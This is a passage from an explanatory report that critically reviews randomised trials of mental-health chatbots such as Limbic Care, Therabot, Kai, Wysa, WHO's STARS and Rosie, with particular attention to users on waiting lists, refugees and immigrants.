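The researchers recruited 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression for the trial through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All were fluent in English and none was in therapy. A computer assigned 322 of them to the app and 218 to a digital workbook, and the researchers later excluded nine workbook users who had been exposed to both. Each participant chose a course on worry, low mood or sleep. The app and the workbook taught the same CBT material in the same order. Participants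 were paid only for filling in the weekly surveys, so they were free to ignore the material.

| Average over six weeks | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Total minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Minutes of use in week six | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Fall in GAD-7 (anxiety) | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Fall in PHQ-9 (depression) | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |

The app clearly held people's attention better than the workbook. The true gap in use is probably a little smaller than the measured one, because 10% of the workbook group printed the workbook and the researchers couldn't track the paper copies. The researchers had also planned to count completed exercises, but they measured minutes instead because they couldn't count exercises in a PDF. Some of the app's extra minutes may be due to typing answers to a chatbot, which takes longer than reading a page.

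Symptoms improved about equally in the two groups. The workbook group started almost a point higher on the GAD-7, so its scores had more room to fall, but when the researchers modeled the rate of improvement, they found no difference between the groups on either scale. Among people who completed the last survey, the data were about six times as likely if the app and the workbook worked equally well as if one worked better. There was no waiting-list group, so some or all of the improvement might have happened without either.

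McFadyen and colleagues suggest that people needed guidance towards the most useful parts of the app. Anxiety fell more in participants who did more of its guided sessions, in which the chatbot explores a problem and then recommends an exercise. But they chose to do those sessions, so this result has the same weakness as the NHS study. Compared with people who had made real use of the workbook, these participants improved more in daily functioning but no more in anxiety, depression or sleep.

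On its page about the earlier preprint, *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024), Limbic says the guided sessions significantly reduced both anxiety and depression. The published paper found no link between the sessions and a reduction in depression.

We can't tell from the trial whether Limbic Care helps people who are in therapy. A therapist would choose the exercise and might ask about it the following week, which could help the extra practice lead to recovery. Still, the trial compared an app with worksheets, as the NHS study did, and unlike that study it assigned people at random. An average of 45 extra minutes with CBT material made no measurable difference to symptoms. Clinics should therefore be wary when a company cites engagement figures as evidence that its app makes patients better.

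### Trials that added a chatbot to therapy

Randomised trials of therapy with and without a chatbot are very rare. *Assessing the Impact of Conversational Artificial Intelligence in the Treatment of Stress* (Danieli, Ciulli and colleagues, 2022) reports one carried out in Italy in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The participants were workers, mostly in their fifties, with stress and mild to moderate anxiety. The researchers assigned them to eight weeks of remote CBT, the same CBT plus a chatbot, the chatbot alone, or a waiting list.

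The chatbot, TEO, helped patients write a note about a stressful event, their beliefs about it and what followed. The next day, it asked how they now felt about the event. Before each weekly session, the therapist received everything the patient had written to TEO.

At the end of treatment, the researchers found no significant difference in outcome between the groups, though there were many significant improvements within the group that had both therapy and TEO. Its average score on a stress questionnaire fell from 22.4 to 11.6, while the score with therapy alone fell from 21.2 to 15.6, just short of statistical significance. These results don't show that adding TEO helped, because a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other don't amount to a significant difference between them.

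Three months later, the stress scores were 16.6 with TEO and 16.9 without it. Anxiety, by contrast, fell more with therapy alone. The average GAD-7 score fell from 9.5 at the start to 4.8 at the three-month follow-up, compared with a fall from 7.1 to 5.8 with therapy plus TEO. With groups this small, either pattern could be due to chance.

The analysis included only 45 of the 60 recruits, of whom 15 had therapy alone and 12 had therapy plus TEO. A comparison of groups this small can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, which is larger than a homework aid is likely to produce. After randomisation, the researchers also moved two people into the therapy groups because they needed closer monitoring, and excluded others who needed standard psychological support. These decisions were clinically sensible but weakened the comparison. The trial does not establish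 whether TEO helped, had no effect or did some harm.

*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care With AI-Enhanced Group Cognitive Behavioral* (Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent pilot with no control group. Romanian university students received four weekly group sessions based on CBT, plus a chatbot that ran on a modern LLM, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The students had symptoms but no current diagnosis, medication or suicidal thoughts. Of the 37 eligible students, 19 started and 17 finished.

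Among those 17, the average anxiety score on the GAD-7 fell from 10.2 to 7.2, an effect size of 0.71 for the change over time. Depression fell by about two points on the PHQ-9, which was not statistically significant. The group sessions could account for all of this, and so could students recovering from a bad month without any help. The high completion rate may be partly due to the €10 that students received for each session.

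The students liked the chatbot, rating its usability at 85 out of 100, but most of them wrote little to it. The median student was active on 23 of 34 days but sent only 15 messages, so "active" can't have meant a conversation each day. Judging from the averages, the students shared 31 conversations with their therapists, 26 of them from one student and five from the other sixteen. Most of the therapists therefore received almost nothing from the chatbot.

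In a discussion afterwards, students said they had used the chatbot at night, when no therapist was available. Some found it easier to be open with a program than with a group of people they didn't know well. Others complained that it kept telling them to breathe and asked again about things they had already explained. One student who really liked the chatbot thought the group meetings had helped much more, because talking honestly to other people had been calming. The study is useful as preparation for a randomised trial, which is how Tulbure and colleagues present it.

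Larger reviews don't fill the gap. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026) covers 23 sets of studies with students. The comparison groups it lists were put on waiting lists or given information, simple digital tools or other chatbots, and none received therapy alone. *A Novel Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Generative AI Tool (Socrates 2.0)*, a 2024 plan for testing an LLM that questions users about their beliefs, had already called for tests of such tools together with CBT.

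### The trial that would settle it

Researchers would have to randomly assign patients starting therapy to do their exercises with a chatbot or on worksheets. Both groups should have the same kind of therapy, the same exercises and the same reminders, and therapists should review their work equally carefully. If only the chatbot group got reminders, a benefit might come from the reminders, which a phone calendar can provide for free.

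The trial would have to be large, because an intention-to-treat analysis includes patients who never open the chatbot. In the NHS study, 61% of patients took up the app. If the same share used a chatbot and it improved their symptoms by 0.3 standard deviations, the average effect among everyone offered it would be about 0.18. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, a trial would need roughly 485 patients in each arm. It would need more if patients had group therapy, because members of the same therapy group tend to have similar results.

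Researchers already run trials of this kind with other digital tools. *Efficacy of blended digital and face-to-face psychotherapy compared to enhanced psychotherapy* is a 2026 German protocol for a trial in people with distressing physical symptoms. The trial adds an interactive online programme to CBT and compares it with passive reading. *Clinical and Cost-Effectiveness of Blended Cognitive Behavioral Therapy or Psychodynamic Therapy* (2026) describes a Belgian trial that will randomise 504 patients with depression to face-to-face or partly online therapy and follow them for six months after treatment ends. Neither trial involves a chatbot, but a similar one could test a chatbot.

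A chatbot trial would have a difficulty that these trials don't, because some patients in the worksheet group would talk to ChatGPT about their exercises anyway. If many did, the trial would underestimate what a chatbot adds. Researchers could hardly forbid it, so they would have to ask both groups regularly what else they were using.

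## Can a chatbot help people who are waiting or have no therapist?

Chatbots can probably give some short-term relief to people with mild or moderate symptoms who would otherwise get nothing. In the two most encouraging trials, people who used a purpose-built LLM chatbot had better scores at the end than people on a researchers' waiting list. Patients waiting for a real clinic are in a different situation because their therapy may start within weeks, and the trial closest to that situation was too small to show whether a chatbot helps them.

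### A trial on a London waiting list

Wysa is a phone app that combines a chatbot with exercises and videos. It uses AI to interpret what the user types, but its replies come from a library that clinicians have approved. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Wysa among people waiting for treatment at three NHS Talking Therapies services in London. The researchers had planned to recruit 480 people. They screened 2,161 patients, invited 625 and randomised 76, with two assigned to Wysa for every one who was not. They lost contact with 30, which left 30 people with Wysa and 16 without.

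After 12 weeks, the average PHQ-9 score had fallen by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. With only 46 people in the trial, the averages could be this close by chance even if Wysa had an effect. A trial that size can reliably detect only a difference of about four points. After the researchers adjusted for starting scores, the plausible range for Wysa's effect was from 2.8 points better to 3.4 points worse. They had set 2 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients, so the result is compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or real harm.

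Patients in both groups had nearly six NHS sessions on average during the 12 weeks, so the researchers were largely testing Wysa alongside the start of treatment. The groups also differed by chance in how long they had been on the waiting list, with an average of 87 days for the Wysa patients and 43 for the comparison group. The researchers recruited fewer patients than planned, partly because the services saw many patients too quickly for them to be eligible.

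The trial is more informative about how patients used the app. Twelve of the 30 never engaged with it. Half of the other 18 sent about 100 messages or more. The researchers interviewed only four patients. All four were glad to have some support while they waited but found the chatbot limited and repetitive. An LLM might do better on that point.

The service needed staff to respond to alerts even though its patients were fairly well. The researchers had excluded people with suicidal thoughts or with scores above 15 on either questionnaire, but four users still triggered the app's escalation function, and the software flagged suicidal language from one user. The trial also required proficiency in English, so it provides no evidence about people with limited English, who may wait longest for a therapist they can talk to.

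### Therabot and its supervisors

Researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States built Therabot, an LLM chatbot further trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. They randomly assigned 210 adults to Therabot or a waiting list. The participants had clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a raised risk of an eating disorder (Xi, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*). *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that Therabot reduced all three kinds of symptoms more than waiting did.

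The effects over four to eight weeks were large, at 0.85–0.90 standard deviations for depression, 0.79–0.84 for anxiety and 0.63–0.82 for eating concerns. News reports gave a simpler figure, a 51% fall in depression symptoms among users with major depression (Fierce Healthcare, *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*). But after eight weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 7.9 points with Therabot and by 4.2 on the waiting list, so about half of the improvement happened without the chatbot. The remaining 3.7 points would still matter to most patients.

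Nicholas Jacobson, who led the project, calls the results comparable to the best outpatient cognitive therapy in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). But the trial had no group treated by a therapist, so he was comparing his users with patients in other studies, who may have been more or less unwell and were recruited differently. Users spent about six hours with the chatbot on average, which Dartmouth equates to eight therapy sessions.

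Clinicians monitored Therabot's responses during the trial. Staff stepped in 15 times over concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. The trial therefore didn't test how Therabot would perform if a company released it without clinicians monitoring it.

### Kai compared with group therapy

Kai is a commercial LLM chatbot that people use through WhatsApp or iMessage. It offers open conversation, exercises from CBT and other therapies, and daily check-ins. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, reports the largest trial so far to compare such a program with human therapists. The researchers randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks of Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. At the end, anxiety in the Kai group was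 2.17 GAD-7 points lower than in group therapy and 2.15 points lower than on the waiting list. Depression in the Kai group was 1.99 points lower than on the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) did not differ between the groups.

The same team published the average scores in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (2026), which appears to describe the same trial with 977 students.

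| Average score | Start | 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7): Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Anxiety: group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Anxiety: waiting list | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Depression (PHQ-9): Kai | 7.6 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Depression: group therapy | 8.2 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Depression: waiting list | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.8 |

Anxiety fell by only 0.9 points among Kai users, and more than half of their advantage arose because students in the other two groups got worse. This doesn't make the comparison with the waiting list unfair, because all three groups lived through the same long period of conflict and instability in Israel. Kai may have protected its users from some of the strain. But a student whose score fell from 7 to 6 had mild anxiety throughout and may not have noticed the change.

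The comparison with group therapy is less convincing as a test of AI against therapists. Group therapy reduced anxiety no more than a waiting list did, so Kai outperformed a treatment that wasn't working for that problem. Each psychologist led about 20 students for 90 minutes a week, or about four and a half minutes per student, while Kai users averaged 82 minutes a week in conversations entirely about themselves. In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani declines to call AI better than therapy and suggests that a weekly group may not have been enough under prolonged stress. The team's registered plan includes a second experiment comparing Kai with individual counselling, which would be a stronger test.

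Among students who started with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more, 56.5% of Kai users were below 10 after 12 weeks, compared with 7.3% of those on the waiting list. The waiting-list figure is surprisingly low, because many people improve without treatment. On the PTSD questionnaire, by contrast, more than half of those who started above the cut-off fell below it in every group, including the waiting list. The general rise in anxiety could partly explain the low figure, but it is still a good reason to replicate the study.

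The lack of benefit for PTSD matters for refugees because PTSD is common among them. Shoshani told HCPLive that the platform was not designed as a trauma treatment. Few of the students had severe symptoms on the trial's four-question PTSD scale, which would also have made a benefit harder to detect.

#### Who was behind the trial

No therapist guided Kai users through the programme, but software screened their messages for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed flagged conversations in real time and could contact the student. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* describes a support team available around the clock. Automated reminders and weekly progress summaries encouraged use, and 61% of students were still active in the final week.

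The trial's entry in the public registry ISRCTN, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), describes it as self-funded. However, the team had ties to Kai.ai. Shoshani is the company's chief psychologist as well as a professor at Reichman University. According to Hurroz's *Times Are Changing*, a blog post from a company with its own AI writing tool, she and another author hold shares in Kai.ai. An assistant without ties to the company carried out the randomisation, which protects the most important step. But the students knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so enthusiasm for a new technology could have influenced their answers.

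The second paper calls the trial preregistered, meaning that the researchers publicly recorded their plan before they began, but by the paper's own dates they registered it on 12 May 2025, after data collection had started on 10 April. They can't have seen final results by then, because the treatment lasted 12 weeks.

#### Less interest in seeing a therapist

Students who used Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy, Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. According to Hurroz, about three in ten students in each group wanted a therapist's help at the start. That share fell among students using Kai, rose among those on the waiting list and stayed about the same among those in group therapy. The researchers had expected Kai to lower interest in therapy and listed this as a hypothesis in the registry.

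A student who feels better may reasonably decide not to see a therapist, but one who still needs treatment may also put it off because a chatbot is easier. The average can't separate the two. Researchers could check by reporting how many of the students who lost interest still scored 10 or more on the GAD-7 or PHQ-9. The stakes are higher for someone on a real waiting list, because giving up a place may mean starting again at the back. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* quotes Shoshani and colleagues describing Kai's role as "an adjunct or early intervention tool".

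Lonely students benefited most from Kai. The estimated benefit for anxiety was 2.9 points among students with high loneliness and 1.1 among those with low loneliness. The loneliest students also used it about twice as much, 124 minutes a week compared with 61. This is encouraging for newly arrived immigrants, many of whom are far from family and friends, but these students were living in their own country and using their own language. Nearly all were Jewish, and the trial required fluent Hebrew.

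### Does it have to be a therapy chatbot?

People without a therapist are more likely to have ChatGPT on their phone than Therabot or Kai. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) compared the two kinds of program directly. The trial came from Palacký University in the Czech Republic, but the participants were native English speakers, mostly in the United States and Canada, and none was receiving psychiatric treatment.

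For three weeks, 44 people had sessions with ChatMind, an LLM chatbot that helps users define a problem and find a small step towards solving it. Another 60 people talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, for ten minutes at least three times a week. A third group of 43 did neither. Compared with that group, PHQ-9 depression scores improved by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot showed a significant benefit on a second depression questionnaire or on the measures of anxiety and well-being.

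Kuta found no significant difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT on any measure. On the PHQ-9, the gap was 0.03 standard deviations. But Kuta chose the sample size to detect a very large effect (1.24), and with groups this small the true difference could easily be 0.4 in either direction. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the two work equally well. Even so, it gives companies that charge for a specialised chatbot reason to show that it works better than ChatGPT.

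ChatGPT users were also more likely to complete all nine conversations (62%, compared with 39% of ChatMind users). Part of that gap may come from how Kuta measured completion, because the app recorded ChatMind sessions while ChatGPT users confirmed each week that they had done theirs. Some participants came through VOS, a well-being app with the same parent company as ChatMind, and may have been unusually keen on such products.

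Kuta reports no adverse events, but this is weak evidence of safety because 104 chatbot users over three weeks are too few to reveal a rare harm, and the trial excluded people under psychiatric treatment. Participants were also told to use ChatGPT as if it were a therapy chatbot, on a schedule, with reminders twice a week, which is quite different from opening it late at night after an argument.

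### How large is the benefit?

Researchers have been testing chatbots on students for nearly a decade. In the best-known early trial, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) gave 70 young adults either Woebot, a scripted CBT chatbot, or an e-book about depression. After two weeks, depression had fallen by 0.44 standard deviations more in the Woebot group, while anxiety had fallen about equally in both groups. Woebot became one of the most widely known mental health apps, but its maker closed it in June 2025. Its founder cited the cost of US regulatory approval and the difficulty of getting approval for newer LLMs.

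Pooled results are more modest than Therabot's. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care* (Abu-Mahfouz, AlFehaid and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 earlier reviews and found a short-term effect of chatbots on depression of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations. That is one to three points on the PHQ-9, assuming a standard deviation of 5. Effects on anxiety and stress were smaller or inconsistent, and few trials followed people beyond 12 weeks.

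These figures mostly describe older technology. Abu-Mahfouz and colleagues searched for reviews up to May 2025, and the trials in those reviews are older still. Kuta notes that even a 2025 meta-analysis of chatbots for young people included only three studies of generative AI. The student trials in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* lasted from seven days to 16 weeks and included both scripted programs and LLMs. An average across such trials can't predict how a particular chatbot will affect a particular patient. In *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, Shroff (2026) reports a recent trial that found no benefit for women during pregnancy and after birth.

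#### Why waiting lists enlarge the effect

Much of the spread between 0.2 and 0.6 depends on what the comparison group gets. People on a researcher's waiting list know they won't be treated yet. Some are disappointed, and some put off other things that might have helped, such as exercise, a self-help book or a call to a clinic, because they expect treatment later. People given the chatbot know they have received something new and expect to improve. They also get reminders, and they then rate their own symptoms.

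Suppose, for example, that depression scores fall by 4 points with a chatbot, 3 points with a workbook that teaches the same exercises and 1 point on a waiting list. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the chatbot's effect is 0.6 against the waiting list, which is the benefit of getting the whole package instead of nothing. Its effect against the workbook is 0.2, which is what the conversation adds to the exercises.

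Real trials show a similar pattern. Therabot and Kai both had clear advantages over waiting lists, but McFadyen and colleagues found no advantage in symptoms for the Limbic Care app over a digital workbook. The programs and participants also differed, so the choice of comparison may not fully explain the results. The waiting-list comparison is more relevant to a person who has no therapist and would never open a workbook, while the workbook comparison is more relevant to a health service that could hand out free workbooks in 20 languages.

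### What a human helper adds

Most chatbots offer unguided self-help, which means users have no regular contact with a trained helper. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2021) pooled individual data from 9,751 people in 39 trials of online CBT programmes. Guided users scored 0.8 points lower on the PHQ-9 than unguided users at the end of treatment, but the researchers found no difference six or 12 months after the start.

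The average benefit of guidance was small, at 0.8 points, but it varied with how severe people's symptoms were at the start. Guidance added little for people with mild symptoms (a PHQ-9 score of 5 to 9) and more for those who started at 10 or above. A service could therefore reasonably give a student with mild low mood an unguided program and reserve its helpers' time for people with moderate or severe depression, who are also most at risk if nobody is paying attention.

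These programmes were not LLM chatbots, and a good chatbot may do some of what a helper does. It can answer a question about an exercise immediately and ask the user to try again. But it is less able to help someone who never opens it. In the London trial, 12 of 30 patients hadn't used Wysa, and a five-minute phone call might have revealed why. Perhaps they couldn't install it, or had started therapy and no longer wanted it. The World Health Organization's STARS, a scripted chatbot for distressed young adults, includes short calls from a trained helper.

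The clinicians monitoring Therabot and Kai looked for signs of danger and bad replies, but did not routinely coach users through the programme. A waiting-list service would need to decide which kind of support it is paying for, monitoring or coaching, because a helper who calls once a week can't respond to a suicidal message sent between calls. Either kind also needs staff who speak the patient's language.

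### Chatbots as a way into care

A chatbot may also help people ask for therapy. People in England can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies without seeing a doctor, usually by phone or an online form. Some services have added a chatbot called Limbic Access to their websites. It asks about the person's symptoms, collects the details the service needs and submits the referral, but it doesn't provide treatment.

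In a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, Habicht and colleagues compared services that introduced this chatbot with similar services that kept ordinary forms, covering 129,400 patients at 28 services. Referrals rose by 15% at services with the chatbot and by 6% at the others. At the services with the chatbot, they rose by 29% among people from ethnic minorities, with rises of 40% among Black people and 39% among Asian people. The largest rise, 179%, was among non-binary people, but this group was so small that a few dozen extra referrals could produce a big percentage.

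The researchers also analysed written feedback from more than 42,000 people. Some valued being able to refer themselves without speaking to a person, and others wrote that answering the chatbot's questions had made them realise they needed help. Both reasons could plausibly apply to people who fear shame or judgment. But a chatbot that asks its questions in English does not help people who read little English.

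The services chose whether to adopt the chatbot. Those that did may also have advertised more, worked with local mosques and churches or redesigned their websites, and any of these could have brought in more patients from minorities. The comparison with similar services reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Limbic also makes the chatbot and employed most of the researchers. In a convincing replication, researchers outside the company would introduce the chatbot at randomly chosen services first.

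A 15% rise in referrals also lengthens the queue for everyone if a service has no more therapists than before. The ethnic categories combine immigrants with people born in Britain, so the 40% figure doesn't show how many immigrants the chatbot reached.

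## What has been tested with refugees and immigrants?

Researchers have tested chatbots far less with refugees and immigrants than with students. The best result comes from Jordan, where a scripted chatbot combined with phone calls reduced anxiety and depression among young adults, some of them Syrian refugees. Participants used it in Arabic, Jordan's own language. A trial with Spanish-speaking mothers in the United States had only 30 participants, and its chatbot answered health questions instead of offering therapy.

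As early as 2016, the American start-up X2AI tested Karim, an Arabic-speaking chatbot, with Syrian refugees in Lebanon. A pilot like that can show whether people are willing to talk to a chatbot, but not whether it helps them.

### A chatbot with phone calls in Jordan

Jordan has about one psychologist for every 900,000 people and hosts the second-most refugees per head of any country, according to Akhtar, de Graaff and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Technology for Adolescents and Youth to Reduce Stress*. WHO designed the chatbot of the same name (STARS) for places like Jordan. It has ten lessons of 20 to 25 minutes, which users are meant to complete in five weeks. The lessons draw on CBT and cover emotions, slow breathing, planning worthwhile activities, solving problems and questioning self-critical thoughts.

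STARS is a scripted chatbot, not an LLM. Users answer by choosing from prewritten replies, and they can pick which fictional character to follow or which relaxation exercise to try. According to *The development of a World Health Organization transdiagnostic chatbot intervention*, this gives them a feeling of choice, but the content is the same for everyone. A good result for STARS is therefore only weak evidence that ChatGPT would help.

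*A guided chatbot-based psychological intervention for psychologically distressed older adolescents* (Bryant, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) reports the main trial, which randomised 344 distressed people aged 18 to 21. Half got the chatbot and five weekly support calls, and the other half got basic information about distress and a list of organisations that offer help. Three months after treatment, the chatbot group had improved more, with an effect size of 0.70 for anxiety and 0.61 for depression. People with more severe symptoms benefited about as much as the others.

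Those are medium to large effects, and they lasted longer than most chatbot trials follow their participants. But the comparison was easy to beat, because a page of information and a list of addresses is little more than a waiting list. Participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. The researchers excluded people at imminent risk of suicide, so "more severe" doesn't include them.

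According to ISRCTN's *Effectiveness of a guided mental health chatbot for youth living in Jordan* (2023), the trial was open to anyone of the right age in Jordan who could read Arabic or English, not only to refugees. The best guide to the share of refugees is the 60-person pilot. *Evaluation of a Guided Chatbot Intervention for Young People in Jordan* reports that 27 of its participants (45%) were Syrian, though the share in the main trial may have been different. The researchers randomised Syrians and other foreigners separately from Jordanians and Palestinians, which kept the trial's two arms balanced by nationality. But the effects of 0.70 and 0.61 are for the whole sample, and the benefit for Syrians could have been smaller.

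The trial also didn't test whether a chatbot can overcome a language barrier. Syrians in either Amman or Hamburg may be unable to pay a psychiatrist or afraid of being seen at the clinic, but those in Hamburg may also need an interpreter. The team translated an English version of the chatbot into Arabic, tested it with young people and reworded it. Users in the rehearsal liked the informal Arabic, which resembled their own text messages.

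### How much did the calls do?

Only the chatbot group received calls, so the trial can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of the weekly calls. The callers had five days of training but were not therapists. They encouraged people, cleared up anything confusing and helped them practise. Someone who finished everything would have spent about four hours with the chatbot and up to 75 minutes on the phone.

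| Average per person | Rehearsal | Main trial |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons completed, out of 10 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Calls answered, out of 5 | 1.9 | about 4 |

In the pilot trial, people who got STARS did not improve significantly more than those who did not, but the trial was too small to detect anything except a very large effect. People used STARS much more in the main trial. People who like the lessons are also more likely to pick up the phone, so a link between calls and lessons does not show that the calls led people to do more lessons.

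Interviews suggest that the calls mattered a lot to users. Dardas, de Graaff and colleagues (2026), in *System-Level Tensions in Scaling Digital Mental Health*, interviewed 21 people involved in the Jordanian trial, including eight users and four helpers. Users described the weekly calls as a main source of support and trusted the helpers because they seemed similar to themselves. One user, who said that visiting a psychiatrist was frowned upon, had benefited from talking to someone who understood without judging. This comment seems to be more about the helper than the decision-tree chatbot. Another user said of the chatbot, "Sometimes I feel like I am talking with a machine."

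An LLM might fix that last complaint, but some of the other problems were unrelated to the quality of the conversation. Some participants shared a phone with their family, which makes it hard to chat privately about the family. In the rehearsal, one person dropped out because they thought the helper might be able to read what they typed. Two others left because the program wasn't what they had expected. The researchers give the example of someone looking for a job.

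The calls are also the hardest part to expand. Helpers need pay and supervision, and one told the interviewers that it was hard to end a call with someone who wanted to talk for more than 20 minutes. A representative of one organisation said cuts in US aid had forced it to reduce staff. Elrha's *Effectiveness of a self-help chatbot for conflict-affected youth*, a summary by the trial's funder, reports that a second trial is under way in Lithuania and that WHO will release STARS if the results are good. A health service that then offered the chatbot without the calls would be using a version that the Jordanian trial didn't test.

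### Without regular calls in Germany and Sweden

Syrian refugees in Germany and Sweden face a language barrier. For roughly their first year and a half in Germany, refugees are entitled only to treatment for acute illness and pain. After that they can use ordinary services, but few professionals speak Arabic and there is little money for interpreters. In *A self-guided digital mental health intervention for Syrian refugees*, Burchert, Alkneme and colleagues (2026) tested a WHO app called Step-by-Step with 559 Syrians in Germany and 184 in Sweden.

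Step-by-Step is an app that looks a little like a chatbot but isn't one. Users read or listen to a story, laid out as text messages, in which a character with troubles like theirs gets help from a health professional. Users then try the same exercises as the character. The app was in Arabic, with audio for people who struggle to read. Helpers who spoke Syrian Arabic natively answered users' messages but did not contact users every week.

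Few users wrote to the helpers (15% in Germany and 8% in Sweden), and more than 80% of participants dropped out in both countries. Three months after the programme, Burchert and colleagues found no significant benefit for distress, daily functioning, PTSD symptoms or the problems that participants had named themselves. Because so many people dropped out, the researchers had to estimate missing scores statistically and could have missed a small benefit. People who finished at least four of the five sessions had somewhat lower distress than the comparison group (0.31 standard deviations). But they had chosen to keep going, so this result has the same weakness as the NHS study of Limbic Care.

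The app had worked better elsewhere. It had small to medium effects in two trials in Lebanon, where helpers contacted users for 15 minutes every week, and small effects in Egypt, where users again had to ask for help.

The weekly contact may explain some of these differences, but the countries differed in other ways too. The researchers recruited in Germany and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic. They also deliberately kept the content unchanged to see whether one version would work everywhere. That version had been adapted for Syrians, Lebanese and Palestinians with the help of Lebanon's health ministry, and a character with worries typical of Beirut may be less helpful to someone waiting for a letter from a German immigration office.

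### A workbook and a weekly call

A refugee organisation that can afford weekly calls might not need a chatbot. *Efficacy of a World Health Organization–Guided Self-Help Intervention for Reducing Psychological Distress* (Nickerson, 2026) reports a trial of *Doing What Matters in Times of Stress*, an illustrated WHO booklet with audio recordings, with 303 Farsi-speaking Afghan refugees around Jakarta. These refugees cannot legally work in Indonesia and may wait indefinitely for another country to take them.

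The researchers assigned 202 people to the booklet and 101 to a group that only answered questionnaires. Each week for five weeks, a helper called the booklet users for 15 to 30 minutes, went through an exercise with them and planned when they would practise it. Distress was 0.56 standard deviations lower in the booklet group than in the other group after treatment, and 0.45 lower a month later. PTSD symptoms also improved more in the booklet group.

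The eight helpers were refugees themselves and had no earlier training in mental health. They received six days of training, then weekly supervision from psychologists. This is a practical way to address a language barrier, because the refugees could speak Farsi with someone who knew what it was like to live in Indonesia as a refugee. It still depended on finding helpers who spoke both English and Farsi, and supervisors to support them.

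The comparison group also spoke to other refugees, who assessed them by video without knowing who had the booklet, so the comparison accounted for some of the benefit of company. But booklet users had more contact with other refugees, so Nickerson can't rule out that the calls helped more than the exercises.

| Programme | Contact with a helper | Effect, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
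| STARS, Jordan | Weekly calls | 0.70 for anxiety and 0.61 for depression after three months |
| Booklet, Indonesia | Weekly calls | 0.56 for distress after treatment, 0.45 a month later |
| Step-by-Step, Lebanon | Weekly calls or messages | Small to medium |
| Step-by-Step, Egypt | Only on request | Small |
| Step-by-Step, Germany and Sweden | Only on request | No significant effect |

The programs with weekly contact did better, although people weren't randomly assigned between the trials. STARS had larger effects than the booklet, but this doesn't show that a chatbot works better, because the two trials used different questionnaires, measured results at different times and studied different people. To find out, researchers would have to give everyone the same calls and randomly assign them to the chatbot or the booklet.

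None of these results necessarily applies to all refugees and immigrants. A farm worker on a seasonal visa may have no free evening for a 25-minute lesson. An asylum seeker may be too worried about an upcoming hearing to practise breathing exercises. A displaced Ukrainian with a job in Poland may mostly need someone to talk to about a husband at the front.

### Rosie, a chatbot for Spanish-speaking mothers

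Rosie is an LLM chatbot for Latina women in the United States who are pregnant or have a young baby. It gives information about health and parenting, on the theory that a mother who can get a reliable answer in Spanish will worry less. Its makers did not design it to provide psychotherapy. Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, tested it with 30 women. All but one listed a Latin American country of origin, most often El Salvador.

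#### How it finds an answer

Rosie uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that if a mother asks in Spanish whether it is normal for her baby to spit up milk, the software looks up relevant text before the LLM writes anything.

1. The software turns her question into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this with the vectors of over four million Spanish passages and picks the 20 closest. The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and around 0 when they are unrelated.
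2. A second model reads the question together with each of the 20 passages, and keeps the ten most relevant.
3. An LLM writes a conversational reply in Spanish, using only the question and those ten passages.
4. The software compares each sentence of the reply with the passages, highlights the sentences that match closely and adds links to the sources.

The passages come from 122 sources, such as US health agencies and medical associations. About half were written in Spanish, and software translated the rest from English. Three native speakers who worked in public health checked a sample of 100 translated documents and rated 97% acceptable or better. They aimed for a neutral Spanish that both Salvadorans and Colombians would understand.

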